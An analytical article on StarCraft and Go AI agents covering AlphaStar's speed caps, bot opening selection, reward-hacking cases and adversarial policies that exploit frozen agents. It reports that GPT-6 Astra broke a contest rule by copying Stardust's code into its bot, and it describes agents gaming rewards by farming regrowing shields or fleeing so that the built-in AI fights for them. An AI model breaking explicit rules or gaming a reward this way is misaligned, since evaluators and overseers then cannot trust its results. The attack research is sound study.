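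Players said that AlphaStar had weaknesses more often than they said what those weaknesses were. Cannon rushes beat it in some games, and it had trouble when too much happened at once. TLO said that when he attacked in several places, it didn't "always catch everything at the same time". He attributed this to its limited camera view, which he considered fair and more human-like.

MaNa's win also relied on drawing AlphaStar's attention to a second place, though he played a much earlier version. All three races can attack in several places at once, which is a natural test for any agent with a camera. But the two accounts don't establish that the later version had the same weakness. In October 2019 MaNa still claimed he could spot some of the system's weaknesses, but he didn't name any in the comment DeepMind published.

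### Robust play or well-executed human plans?

DeepMind said league training had made AlphaStar robust. The ladder results partly support this, since an agent with an obvious flaw would have struggled to reach Grandmaster with any race, even against people who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar.

The later league also seemed to make lasting progress. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium mixture of all the players saved so far. Most of the weight went to recent players. One player saved on day 20, for example, had weight in the mixture at first but none five days later, because newer players did better. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players should have kept returning to the mixture.

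Even so, we can't tell from this what the newer agents had learned. They may have found better strategies or used the same ones with better timing and control, and either would push older players out of the equilibrium.

The case for invention rests partly on professionals' opinions of the games. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called AlphaStar's style unimaginably unusual and wondered how much of StarCraft professionals had really explored. The early version had similarly surprised TLO. Their opinions deserve some weight because they know what people normally play. But TLO was on the AlphaStar team and co-wrote its paper, and Kelazhur and MaNa appear in its acknowledgments for their advice.

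A more sceptical reading is that AlphaStar mostly carried out human plans very well. MaNa said the early version played with "a very human style". Training kept the agents close to human choices throughout, and DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge of human play. On this reading, league training mainly improved the agents' judgement about when to use a familiar plan and their control while carrying it out.

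League training raised the rating of AlphaStar's Protoss agent by 2668 points, its Zerg agent by 2291 and its Terran agent by 2101. These gains don't show whether the agents found new strategies, because a rating could rise from a new opening or from losing fewer units in each fight. AlphaStar's unusual choices could also be mistakes. For example, surplus workers can be a clever investment or a waste of resources, depending on how soon the player needs them.

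DeepMind published all the ladder replays, so researchers could test more directly whether AlphaStar's openings were original. They could take its first 20 buildings and units in each game and find the closest build order among the 971,000 human replays used in training. An opening far from its closest human match would be unusual. Researchers would then need to test whether it won more often than that match when the same agent controlled the units in both, because a good player can win with an odd opening that is no better than the usual one.

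An agent can be inventive or robust without having found a broken strategy, meaning one that wins on every map and in every matchup. It might win with only familiar openings because opponents can't handle its unit control, or it might invent an opening that works only once. To show that one of AlphaStar's plans was broken, DeepMind would have had to make the agent use that plan every game, give strong opponents time to look for counters, and repeat the test on each map and in each matchup.

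### Pluto and its record of openings

Pluto, a Brood War agent that appeared in July 2026, plays all three races with one neural network, which handles both the economy and the fighting. Its project page, *Pluto*, describes training by self-play, with no scripted play. AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race. Because Pluto uses the same weights for all three, what it learns about retreating with one race could improve its play with another, but bad habits could also spread.

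Pluto chooses its opening with a bandit, a rule that favours whatever has won so far while still trying alternatives. The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. One common version picks the opening with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where opening $i$ has won $w_i$ of $n_i$ games, $N$ is the total number of games, and $c$ controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for openings that the program has rarely tried. Suppose one opening has won 12 of 20 games and another has won 2 of 4. With $c = 0.5$, their scores are about 0.80 and 0.95, so the program tries the second one again, although its win rate is lower. *Pluto* doesn't specify which version of the rule it uses.

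Pluto keeps a separate file of wins and losses for each opponent. An invented example shows when this is useful.

| Opening | Win rate against opponent X | Win rate against opponent Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 80% | 55% |

A program that had to use one opening against both opponents should choose A and would win 60% of its games. If it kept a separate record for each opponent, it could learn to play B against X and C against Y, and eventually win close to 80%. But if A won 90% of games against both, the program would learn to play A against each of them, and separate records would not help.

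Pluto's design therefore suggests that its author expected the best opening to vary with the opponent, or at least didn't want to rule that out. Results from scripted bots support this caution. At AIIDE in 2022, Steamhammer used the same Zerg opening against two Protoss bots and won 69% of 52 games against PurpleWave but only 8% of 13 against Stardust.

The bandit is still only indirect evidence. A programmer might include one even if a single opening usually won, because it is easy to add and protects against opponents who learn to counter that opening. The files would be more informative than the rule. If they showed the same opening winning against dozens of strong opponents, it would be a good candidate for a general strategy. Each file combines one opponent's games across maps, so researchers would also need to know which map each game was played on to check whether the opening worked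 on all of them.

The files also list each opening by name, with a "mask". In machine learning, a mask usually blocks some of a network's options, so Pluto's masks may restrict what it can build. If so, the bandit selects a plan from a fixed set and the network determines how to carry it out. It is unclear from the page whether a person or the training process defined that set, and therefore whether a successful opening counts as the agent's own discovery.

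### Pluto's results so far

*Pluto* doesn't list results by race, map or opponent, or identify a favourite plan or known counter. A little evidence comes from a competition for bots written by language models. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reported in early October that a bot written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten the other high-level bots in the competition, and that only its contest with Pluto was undecided. The article calls Pluto a human's bot and groups it with hand-written programs such as Stardust, but a person wrote only the training system, and Pluto learned to play through training.

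According to Infobae, the model had first downloaded a copy of Stardust, and the organiser, Kai McPheeters, reverted its code before letting it continue. A copy should at least break even with the original, but it contains no new strategy.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the benchmark that the competition grew out of. Each language model gets one hour to write a Protoss bot and can use practice games to improve it. The finished bots are scripts, even though an AI system wrote them. Each pair of bots plays six games, all Protoss against Protoss, with two each on Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene and Destination. If the October competition used the same settings, even a perfect record for Pluto would cover only one matchup on three maps and leave its Terran and Zerg play untested.

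A ladder rating would cover more opponents but soon go out of date. Scott reports in *Steamhammer* that his random-race version plays better than the previous release but has a lower rating, because rival bots have improved rapidly in recent months. He suspects their developers are using AI to write code. An opening that beats most of the ladder in July could therefore face much better defences in October. Researchers would need repeated games against the same opponents on every map to find out whether Pluto has a general strategy, and they would need separate results for each of its three races.

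### Why there is no general rate

The published counts are not enough to work out what share of the plans that agents discover are exploits, or what share of those exploits work on every map and in every matchup. AlphaStar's researchers counted wins, ratings and cycles among players in their league, but these don't give the number of plans, because a saved player may use several plans or share one with other players.

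Counting plans requires deciding when two of them are different. A cannon rush may use three hiding places on one map and three others on the next. These could count as one exploit that works on two maps, or as six exploits that each work on one. The second method would make general exploits look much rarer in the same games.

The number of exploits counted also depends on the win rate required. Suppose that 100 exploiters have win rates spread evenly between 40% and 80%. Then 75 of them win more than half their games, but only 25 reach AlphaStar's threshold of 70%. Testing against weaker opponents would raise both numbers.

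The answer also depends on when in training researchers sample the agents. In the league that produced AlphaStar's first version, quick rushes were common early in training and then disappeared. The rate of successful rushes would therefore be high in a sample from the first days and low among the final agents. Neither rate would describe StarCraft as a whole, because the league was designed to find and remove weaknesses.

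Finding no broken strategy in a small sample would not rule them out. If researchers tested 20 randomly chosen plans in every setting and none was broken, up to 14% of all such plans could still be broken, at the 95% confidence level. AlphaStar's final ladder test covered three agents and averaged two or three games for each combination of map and races.

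## Advantages that carry across maps and matchups

An exploit that works in dozens of settings probably relies on something they all share, because it is very unlikely to work in each one for a different reason. All StarCraft games share an engine and a way of giving orders. Training adds a reward, and a competition adds rules about how entrants may build their programs. Programs have found advantages in each of these, though several would be useless in an ordinary game.

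### How control can beat a better army

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). The average over a whole game is a poor guide to control because a fight may last only a few seconds. A player at 1,000 APM gives 83 orders in a five-second fight and can then slow down until the next one. Many actions, such as repeating a move order, change nothing, so players distinguish raw APM from effective APM.

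Good orders can do the work of extra soldiers. Suppose $A$ Stalkers fight $B$ enemy units, and every unit can shoot all the time. Each Stalker destroys enemies at rate $a$, and each enemy destroys Stalkers at rate $b$:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -bB.$$

The quantity $aA^2 - bB^2$ then stays constant throughout the fight, and the Stalkers win if it is positive. With 20 units on each side, $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the enemy has the better unit, and 11 or 12 enemies survive after all the Stalkers die. If the Stalkers' player pulls each one back just before it dies, so that the enemy wastes 40% of its fire, $b$ falls to 0.9 and the Stalkers win with about six left, despite being the weaker unit.

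Stalkers suit an agent that relies on unit control because an upgrade lets them teleport a short distance. But only Protoss players have Stalkers, so the agent can carry over its skill in handling units from one race to another, but it needs a suitable unit for each.

Two players with the same APM can also differ in precision. Under Fitts's law, a standard result about pointing, the time to reach a target grows with $\log_2(2D/W)$, where $D$ is the distance to the target and $W$ its width. Suppose a player needs 0.1 seconds for each unit of that logarithm, and the cursor is 600 pixels away. Clicking on a group 300 pixels wide takes 0.2 seconds, but clicking on one wounded Stalker 30 pixels wide takes 0.53 seconds. At that rate, the player could pick out nine single Stalkers in five seconds. AlphaStar gave orders directly by coordinates and unit identifiers, so targeting something small took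 it no longer than targeting something large.

### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ten wins against professionals in January 2019, many viewers objected that the agent had won simply by being faster. Most of the complaints were about its Stalkers, which it used to fight on three fronts at once while teleporting individual units out of danger.

DeepMind capped how many actions the agent could take in time windows of four different lengths. It based the caps on data from human players, and any actions over a cap had no effect.

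| Period | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

These caps allowed very short bursts of rapid actions. An agent could take all 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then wait four seconds.

*Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a forum post summarising an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, reports that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second. The five-second figure seems to break DeepMind's cap. DeepMind said this was because the game's own counter, which viewers saw, counts some actions more than once.

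Pietikäinen also suggested why the caps were so high. AlphaStar had learned from human replays, which are full of pointless repeated clicks, and may have needed high caps to click the same way. One forum reply pointed out that pointless clicks don't win fights. Pietikäinen's objection therefore works only if the agent later used the spare clicks for useful orders and DeepMind didn't lower the caps.

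DeepMind's chart made the comparison harder. It showed TLO with more actions per minute (APM) than AlphaStar, but much of his total came from holding down rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command. DeepMind explained this in a note added five days after the announcement and acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), from the research group AI Impacts, made the most careful comparison. It examined about ten bursts in each of AlphaStar's five games against MaNa and in each of 15 games between professionals. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar looked slower by the usual measures, averaging 180 APM to MaNa's 270 and peaking at 495 over five seconds to his 615. But MaNa reached his peaks early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers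 and his main building, which had little effect on the result. AlphaStar reached its peaks in combat, where it concentrated fire on the weakest units, disabled others by lifting them off the ground and kept its own army out of vulnerable positions.

| Five-second bursts | Professionals | AlphaStar against MaNa |
|---|---|---|
| Usual peak in combat | 200–350 APM | above 400 APM on 14 occasions |
| Lowest combat peak in a win | 215 APM | just under 500 APM |

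Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. Serral, then one of the world's best players, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds in one of the games, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to produce units. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 APM in a fight without such repeated inputs.

He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. His figures are good evidence that the agent was faster in fights, but weaker evidence that speed decided the games, because an agent that chooses its targets and timing well also gets more from each order. He also chose the bursts by hand and sometimes couldn't separate combat orders from production orders.

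A reader's comment under the blog post *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* relays a claim from Pietikäinen that AlphaStar would attack uphill through a choke with a badly chosen army and still win. If that is accurate, unit control made up for both the wrong units and bad terrain, two of the main things that tie a strategy to one setting. But the account is second-hand and doesn't say how often this happened.

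### What a camera costs

In its ten wins, AlphaStar could see everything its units saw, anywhere on the map, while MaNa and TLO had to move a camera. DeepMind estimated that a game took about 1,000 actions without camera moves and two to three times as many with them. The wider view also made it easier to fight in several places at once, which Korzekwa thought AlphaStar did very effectively against MaNa.

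The agent that lost the rematch had to use a camera. Korzekwa noticed that it split its forces less readily and was worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. He suspected that it lost mostly because of the camera and its short training.

AlphaStar's wider view and faster bursts of actions don't depend on the map, so much of its strength might carry over to other maps. DeepMind tested this by accident when someone left the map setting blank for an internal leaderboard, and agents trained on a single map played on all the ladder maps. They were still quite strong, though weaker than on the map they had trained on. This suggests that some of their strength was general and some was specific to that map. However, DeepMind gave no win rates, and the result doesn't separate control from other general skills, such as running an economy.

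### The limits DeepMind added

Before testing AlphaStar on the public ladder, DeepMind gave it a camera and stricter action limits, which DeepMind (2019) says it set in collaboration with TLO. The new cap was 22 actions in any five seconds, down from 50. An agent using its full allowance could still take 264 actions a minute, compared with 300 under the old caps. If both limits count actions the same way, the new one reduced long-run speed by only 12% but more than halved the largest five-second burst, and bursts matter most in a fight.

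Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) justified such limits by arguing that Blizzard designed the game around human speed, so removing them would change the nature of the game. They report that AlphaStar's peak action rates on the ladder were well below those of human players. It also reacted with a delay because it needed time to compute each action and send it over the network.

The new limits didn't settle the argument. In the players' forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*, one poster explained that the ladder version of AlphaStar still received data about units rather than an image. It overlooked nothing inside its camera view and never misclicked. The poster was also unsure whether AlphaStar could select scattered units with a single action. A human who drags a box around a crowd selects everything inside it, so may need several actions to pick out five wounded units.

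Some players had instead proposed making clicks less accurate the faster they followed one another, which would have limited precision as well as speed.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with all three races under the stricter limits, so it didn't need the bursts of speed seen in January to play well. Its ladder ratings were less impressive than its 10–0 record against professionals. The stricter limits may explain part of that drop, but DeepMind had also changed the maps, matchups and agents, and the opponents were different, so we can't tell how much. In DeepMind's smaller experiments, looser speed limits during training produced weaker agents.

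### Does winning by control count?

Whether unit control can produce a broken strategy depends on who counts as a competent opponent. A plan based on fast Stalkers could be broken in every Protoss matchup against humans who can't issue the necessary orders, but a program with the same interface could copy it in Protoss versus Protoss.

One argument for counting such wins is that Blizzard sets the cost and strength of a unit such as the Stalker according to how well people use it. A poster in the forum thread *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* (2019) wrote that the game's balance depends on what players can do with each unit, and that a program can do far more than a person. If a program gets 50% more value from each Stalker than people do, the unit is too cheap for that program on every map. On this view, the program has found a real imbalance, but one that exists only for players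 with its abilities.

The usual argument against counting these advantages is that they reveal nothing about strategy. Madan, in *Considerations for comparing video-game AI agents with humans*, points out that nobody would be surprised that programs have superhuman reactions and precision. Researchers chose StarCraft to study planning with hidden information, and an agent that wins every fight can avoid much of that problem.

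A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* thought the debate about fairness was misguided. The commenter argued that if DeepMind matched human actions per minute, critics could still complain about perfect clicks, and if it added a virtual mouse, they could complain that human eyes can't take in a whole screen. Some experienced players also reject the distinction between speed and thought. They say that how fast people can decide what to do limits them more than their fingers do, so quick control is itself a form of skill.

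That last point is a good reason to admire fast play, but it doesn't change what the agent's opponents can do. Anyone who claims a strategy is broken has to specify the speed, view and precision of both players, as well as the game version. When an agent with the January interface plays a human, control is the most plausible source of a strategy that wins almost everywhere. When both players have equal interfaces, the advantage from control should mostly disappear, and nobody has published games that show otherwise.

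### Agents that let shields regrow

Controlling units well helps an agent win, but a fault in the reward can lead it to do something other than try to win. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge in 2019. In its small battles, a separate learned agent controls each unit of one army, with no economy to run or build order to choose.

An untrained team rarely wins, so the designers also rewarded damage. This led the agents to let Protoss shields regrow and then attack them again. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents did this even when they could have killed the units.

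A calculation with invented rewards shows why this pays. Five Zealots have 50 points of shield and 100 points of health each. Suppose a team earns one point for each point of damage and 200 for winning. Killing all five earns 950. Stripping only their shields earns 250, and the team can earn it again once the shields have regrown. If a reward one cycle later is worth $\delta$ times as much as a reward now, endless repetition is worth

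$$250(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{250}{1-\delta},$$

which is more than 950 whenever $\delta$ exceeds about 0.74. A perfectly timed team could do better still by collecting shield damage until just before the time limit and then killing the Zealots. Learned agents don't necessarily manage that, which may be why the win rate fell in the 2021 experiment with Stalkers and Zealots.

Dharna and colleagues don't say how many battles Samvelyan's agents behaved like this in. Only one such battle is identified in the 2021 experiment. The trick needs enemies with shields, so it could carry over to many layouts but can't appear in the same form against Terran or Zerg units. It is also harmful in an ordinary game, where damaging the same shield repeatedly has no benefit and gives the opponent time to bring reinforcements.

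Other reward faults may be present on every map but can be exploited on only one. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, circled there without finishing the race, and scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have learned this if the designers had laid out the targets differently or left out the lagoon.

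### Agents that handed over the fight

Jakob Foerster, another of the designers, described the agents that ran out of the "field of control" and left the built-in AI to fight for them. These agents trained without the extra reward for damage. Their results improved, and until the researchers watched the battles, they thought the agents were learning to fight.

The designers changed how the program handled the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the behaviour as a fault in the reward. The order of the two discoveries is unclear, because Dharna and colleagues place the escape after the shield problem was fixed, while Foerster places it in the first experiments.

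Foerster doesn't say how many battles were affected either, but this exploit looks more general than the shield trick. Every battle has a boundary and the built-in AI can command units of any race, so running away might have triggered the same handover in all of them.

The exploit would not necessarily have won all of these battles, because the built-in AI also controls the enemy. Handing over control should produce a roughly even fight when the armies are equal, and a team that starts with fewer or weaker units should usually lose. The exploit is still a large improvement for an untrained team, because it provides competent control wherever the team fights. It would do nothing on the public ladder, where no built-in AI is available to take over.

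Faults in the full game could be more useful. In Brood War, the BWAPI interface doesn't limit how many orders a program can give, which lets programs slide buildings across the ground and walk soldiers over walls. One of the early Brood War competitions banned both tricks as cheating. Walking over walls would help on any map where the defender relies on a wall, and every race has ground soldiers. It is probably the closest thing to a general engine exploit in the full game, though an opponent in a mirror matchup could do the same.

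A game with unequal roles has no such limit. Dharna and colleagues also recount a hide-and-seek experiment in which the playing area at first had no outer boundary. The hiders, who got a head start, learned to pick up a movable wall and run backwards forever while holding it between themselves and the seekers. The seekers could not counter this strategy because it depended on the open playing area, which they could not change. The hiders always won until the researchers enclosed the area.

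### A borrowed bot in StarSkirmish

The newest example comes from StarSkirmish, a test in which language models write Protoss bots rather than play the game themselves. In the ordinary version of the test, the bots by GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for second place, according to Infobae, and no model's bot had yet ranked above the best one written by a human.

In October 2026, the two models competed in StarSkirmish: Hillclimb, a longer contest in which each had to improve its bot and work up through several levels of opponent. Bauer explains in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could practise against established bots but were expressly forbidden to read their source code. Astra downloaded Stardust, the bot with the outstanding 2021 tournament record, and built Stardust's code into its own entry. Kicevski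 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, dates this to a match on 2 October in which Astra's bot was struggling.

Spectators noticed the change, according to 24tv's *GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI змусили грати у відеогру*. McPheeters, the organiser, then restored Astra's code to an earlier version. The reports establish that Astra broke an explicit rule and gained access to a much stronger program, but the description of it in headlines as frustrated is a guess about its motives.

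People have taken similar shortcuts. Stardust's licence forbids anyone to enter a modified copy in a StarCraft AI competition without the author's written consent. Bauer quotes the author as saying he added this condition because barely changed copies of his earlier bot, Locutus, flooded tournaments in 2018.

Copying a strong bot works on any map because it happens before the map loads. It doesn't depend on race either, since Astra could have looked for a strong Zerg program if the contest had required Zerg bots. Copying requires only internet access, a published program better than the entrant's own, and a referee who doesn't notice the copying.

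But the copied program plays no better than the original. An exact copy of the 2023 version of Stardust, for example, would have the same trouble with PurpleWave on Destination, one of StarSkirmish's three maps. Any wins by the copy would be evidence about Stardust's plans, not about a new plan of Astra's.

Astra's wins after McPheeters restored its code are better evidence of what it could write. The restoration removed Stardust's code from the bot, but Astra may still have been able to draw on what it had read, so some of Stardust's ideas could have returned in new code. A clean test would use a fresh copy of the model that had never opened Stardust's code.

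## Weaknesses of a single trained agent

An exploiter in a league has to beat an agent that keeps learning. Once developers release an agent, its weights usually stop changing, and anyone with a copy can train a new opponent against it for as long as they like. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy and the frozen agent its victim. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, write the attacker's aim as

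$$\min_{\alpha} U_v(\pi_v, \alpha),$$

where $U_v$ is the reward that the victim's fixed policy $\pi_v$ can expect against the attacker $\alpha$. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the ideal attacker is simply the best response to the victim. In a cooperative game, the attacker could meet this aim by refusing to help, so the idea works best in contests like StarCraft.

The attacker may beat the victim without being good at the game. An agent trained by self-play mostly practises positions that come up in its own games. Suppose one kind of position comes up once in 100,000 games, and the agent loses 95% of the time from there. Fixing this weakness would raise its average win rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so training hardly corrects it. An opponent who can reach that position every time would win 95% of games against the agent, even if most other players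 could easily beat that opponent.

In You Shall Not Pass, a simulated robot game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained a blocker that moved strangely and held the runner to wins in 26% of games. When they hid the blocker from the runner, the runner won 98% of games. It could evidently run well enough, but seeing the strange movements made it fail.

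### How to train an attacker

Guo and colleagues first freeze the victim. This makes it a fixed part of the game for the attacker, so ordinary single-player reinforcement learning applies. The attacker sees only what a normal player would see. It has no access to the victim's network, observations or estimate of who is winning, which the Minimax Exploiter would need.

It does need to know the victim's rewards. An older attack by Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker to maximise only its own reward. Guo and colleagues instead maximise the difference

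$$V_\alpha(s) - V_v(s),$$

where $V_\alpha$ and $V_v$ are the future rewards that the attacker and the victim can expect from situation $s$.

The two aims differ when a game also rewards something other than winning. In the StarCraft II experiments, agents received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus extra reward for killing enemies and collecting resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each player collects 2.5 in extra reward in a long game and 0.2 in a short one. An attacker would score 1.5 for losing the long game and 1.2 for winning the short one, so the older attack's aim of maximizing the attacker's own reward would favor the long loss. The newer attack's aim is to maximize the attacker's reward minus the opponent's, which is −2 for the long loss and 2 for the short win, so it would favor winning.

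Guo and colleagues argue that players can always see these rewards, but the fog of war normally hides how much an opponent has mined. An attacker would probably have to train on a private copy of the game that reveals this information. Training was fairly short, and in StarCraft II the attacker stopped improving after about 1.05 million iterations.

### The StarCraft II attack

These games were Zerg against Zerg on a small map designed for training agents. Guo and colleagues, who don't name the map, chose it because training on a standard map takes too much computing power. Each agent picked from 165 ready-made commands, such as constructing a building or attacking, instead of controlling the mouse and camera. The victim had learned by reinforcement learning and won more than 94% of its games against each of seven levels of the built-in AI.

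The new attacker beat this victim in 98% of games, while the older method won 31%. Most of that gap came from the extra rewards. When Guo and colleagues removed them and counted only wins, draws and losses, both methods reached 98%, but training took about twice as long.

A third attacker, which tried only to reduce the victim's reward, never won or drew a game. The two bases start in different corners, so an attacker has to build an army and cross the map before it can interfere with the victim. In the robot games, the players meet almost at once, and an attacker can do well just by spoiling the opponent's play. A StarCraft attacker therefore has to play at least well enough to run an economy and reach the position it needs.

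The successful attacker may not have found a blind spot. Hiding its units from the victim raised the victim's share of wins and draws only from 2% to 24%, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this attacker may just have been the stronger player. The older attacker fits the idea of a blind spot better, since the victim won 18% of games when it could see that attacker's units and 65% when it couldn't. The victim apparently did better by following its own plan than by reacting to what it saw.

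The victim also had many ordinary weaknesses. Guo and colleagues later retrained it on an equal mix of games against the attacker and normal games. Its win rate against another regular agent rose from 46% to 83%, a large gain for an agent that was supposedly well trained already. The built-in AI, its opponent during development, was also a poor test because it plays so narrowly. A 98% win rate against this agent is weak evidence of how easily someone could beat AlphaStar.

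### Abusing the rules

Guo and colleagues also report that their method can exploit a game's "unfairness", but they found this in Sumo Ants, not StarCraft II. In Sumo Ants, two four-legged robots try to push each other off a round platform. If one falls off without touching the other, the game is a draw. The attacker learned to jump off the platform at once, and it won or drew about 88% of its games in the main experiment.

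The scoring explains why only the new attacker did this. A win scores 1,000 points, and a loss or a draw scores −1,000, so the older attacker gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw. The new attacker does gain, because a draw also gives the victim −1,000, which raises the difference between their scores from −2,000 to 0. An early StarCraft II agent used a similar trick when it lifted its Terran buildings out of reach to force a tie.

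This attack needed nothing from the victim, so it should work against any opponent. To test how well each attack worked on a new opponent, Guo and colleagues ran each attacker against a second agent that it hadn't trained against. The table gives the share of games that the best attacker won or drew. Kick And Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and Sumo Humans is the sumo game with two-legged robots.

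| Game | Against the victim | Against a second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 91% | 70% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 89% | 60% |
| Sumo Humans | 94% | 82% |
| Sumo Ants | 89% | 88% |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 92% |

The rule trick lost almost nothing, while the attacks that confused a particular opponent lost 12 to 29 percentage points. The StarCraft II attack carried over nearly as well as the rule trick. Both Zerg agents could have had the same weakness, which is plausible because they learned in similar ways, or the attacker could have been better than both of them. The second agent played the same race on the same map, so only the opponent changed.

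An attacker can learn to beat a strong agent by practising against a weaker one. Guo and colleagues trained one against a mediocre StarCraft II agent, and the attacker then won 90% of its games against the well-trained agent.

### Retraining and its limits

The obvious defence is to retrain the victim against the attacker. In StarCraft II, retraining against the new attacker raised the victim's share of wins and draws against it from 2% to 89%. Retraining against the older attacker barely helped against the new one, with the victim winning or drawing only 4% of games.

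A developer could keep retraining the victim and the attacker in turn. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this for ten rounds in four games, including StarCraft II, and the agents did not converge. As in self-play, each new version can beat its latest opponent without becoming stronger overall.

PATROL, the training method that they propose instead, keeps several pairs of agents. Each agent practises against whichever opponent in the collection does best against it. Write $V(s,t)$ for the first player's expected reward, and let $u$ and $v$ be the strongest opponents in the collection for $t$ and $s$. Training tries to close the gap

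$$E = V(u,t) - V(s,v).$$

If the collection contained every possible strategy, $E$ would be the sum of the two agents' exploitabilities, and a gap of zero would mean they had reached a Nash equilibrium. The paper proves that training converges to such an equilibrium, but the proof assumes a collection large enough to include the strongest possible opponents. The main experiments used two pairs of agents. If all four built up peacefully and none could stop a rush, the gap could be zero even though any competent rusher would beat them all.

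Even so, the method improved the StarCraft II agents, which won about 75% of their games against agents trained by ordinary self-play. Guo and colleagues then attacked the improved agents with the older method and with one that tries to change the victim's actions as much as possible. Neither attack did better on average than the agent's own training partner, which won about half its games. The attacks were again trained for about a million steps, so a longer attack might have succeeded.

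Guo and colleagues tested the 2021 attack on the PATROL defence only in You Shall Not Pass, not in StarCraft II. This omission matters little if the StarCraft II experiments rewarded only the final result, because the 2021 attack then has the same aim as the older one. Guo and colleagues don't name the map or the races used in the StarCraft II games, so readers can't tell from the results whether the defence works in more than one setting.

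### Bystanders in small battles

A newer StarCraft test uses attackers that never fight the victim. Peng, Zheng and colleagues added neutral units, which belong to neither army, to battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*, 2025). The neutral units learn to disrupt the victim's army through the space they share with it, and they receive reward when that army takes damage or is slow to complete its task.

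The attackers can't see the whole battle or the victim's rewards, so a second network estimates the attackers' reward from what they have seen so far. In a battle between two groups of eight Marines, two attackers needed 2 million training episodes with this estimate and 18 million with a more traditional reward.

Peng and colleagues report that the attack cut the victims' win rate by 87% in that battle. In three others, including one Colossus against 30 Zerglings, the reduction was 90% to 96%. The method therefore works with different units, but these results don't show that a single trained attacker could work in more than one battle. A human player couldn't use the attack on the ladder, because an ordinary match has no third party to stand in the way. The results do suggest that the victims had learned to fight in an uncluttered space and coped badly with something unfamiliar in it.

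### The attack on KataGo

The StarCraft victims were fairly weak, so beating them doesn't show whether a very strong agent also has blind spots. Go provides a better test. KataGo, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker.

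This attacker had more help than the ones in StarCraft, because it could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It found an attack that makes KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late, and it loses the whole ring. An amateur would notice the threat and save the stones. The three players therefore form a cycle: KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

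The same attacker also won a few percent of its games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. An opponent this weak should never beat them. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the plan from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a KataGo bot online. The attack therefore relies on a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves.

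KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

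Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none stopped the new ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general principle. The result for the different type of network also suggests that the weakness comes from how these programs learn, not from one network's design.

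The Go experiments show that a superhuman agent can have a blind spot that a weak player can exploit, and that similar training can give different programs related blind spots. KataGo could see the whole board, so such a failure doesn't require hidden information. But Go has one standard board and no races, so while a new Go program is comparable to a new StarCraft opponent, nothing in these experiments is comparable to a longer rush path or a different set of units. Many StarCraft plans also depend on a particular ramp or route, whereas a ring of stones can form almost anywhere on a Go board.

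An agent's blind spot may be harder for a human to exploit in StarCraft than in Go. A Go player has time to think about each move, so the researcher could carry out the plan by hand. A StarCraft player who knows the blind spot still has to control an army in real time, and may lose before reaching the right position.

### Searching by situation

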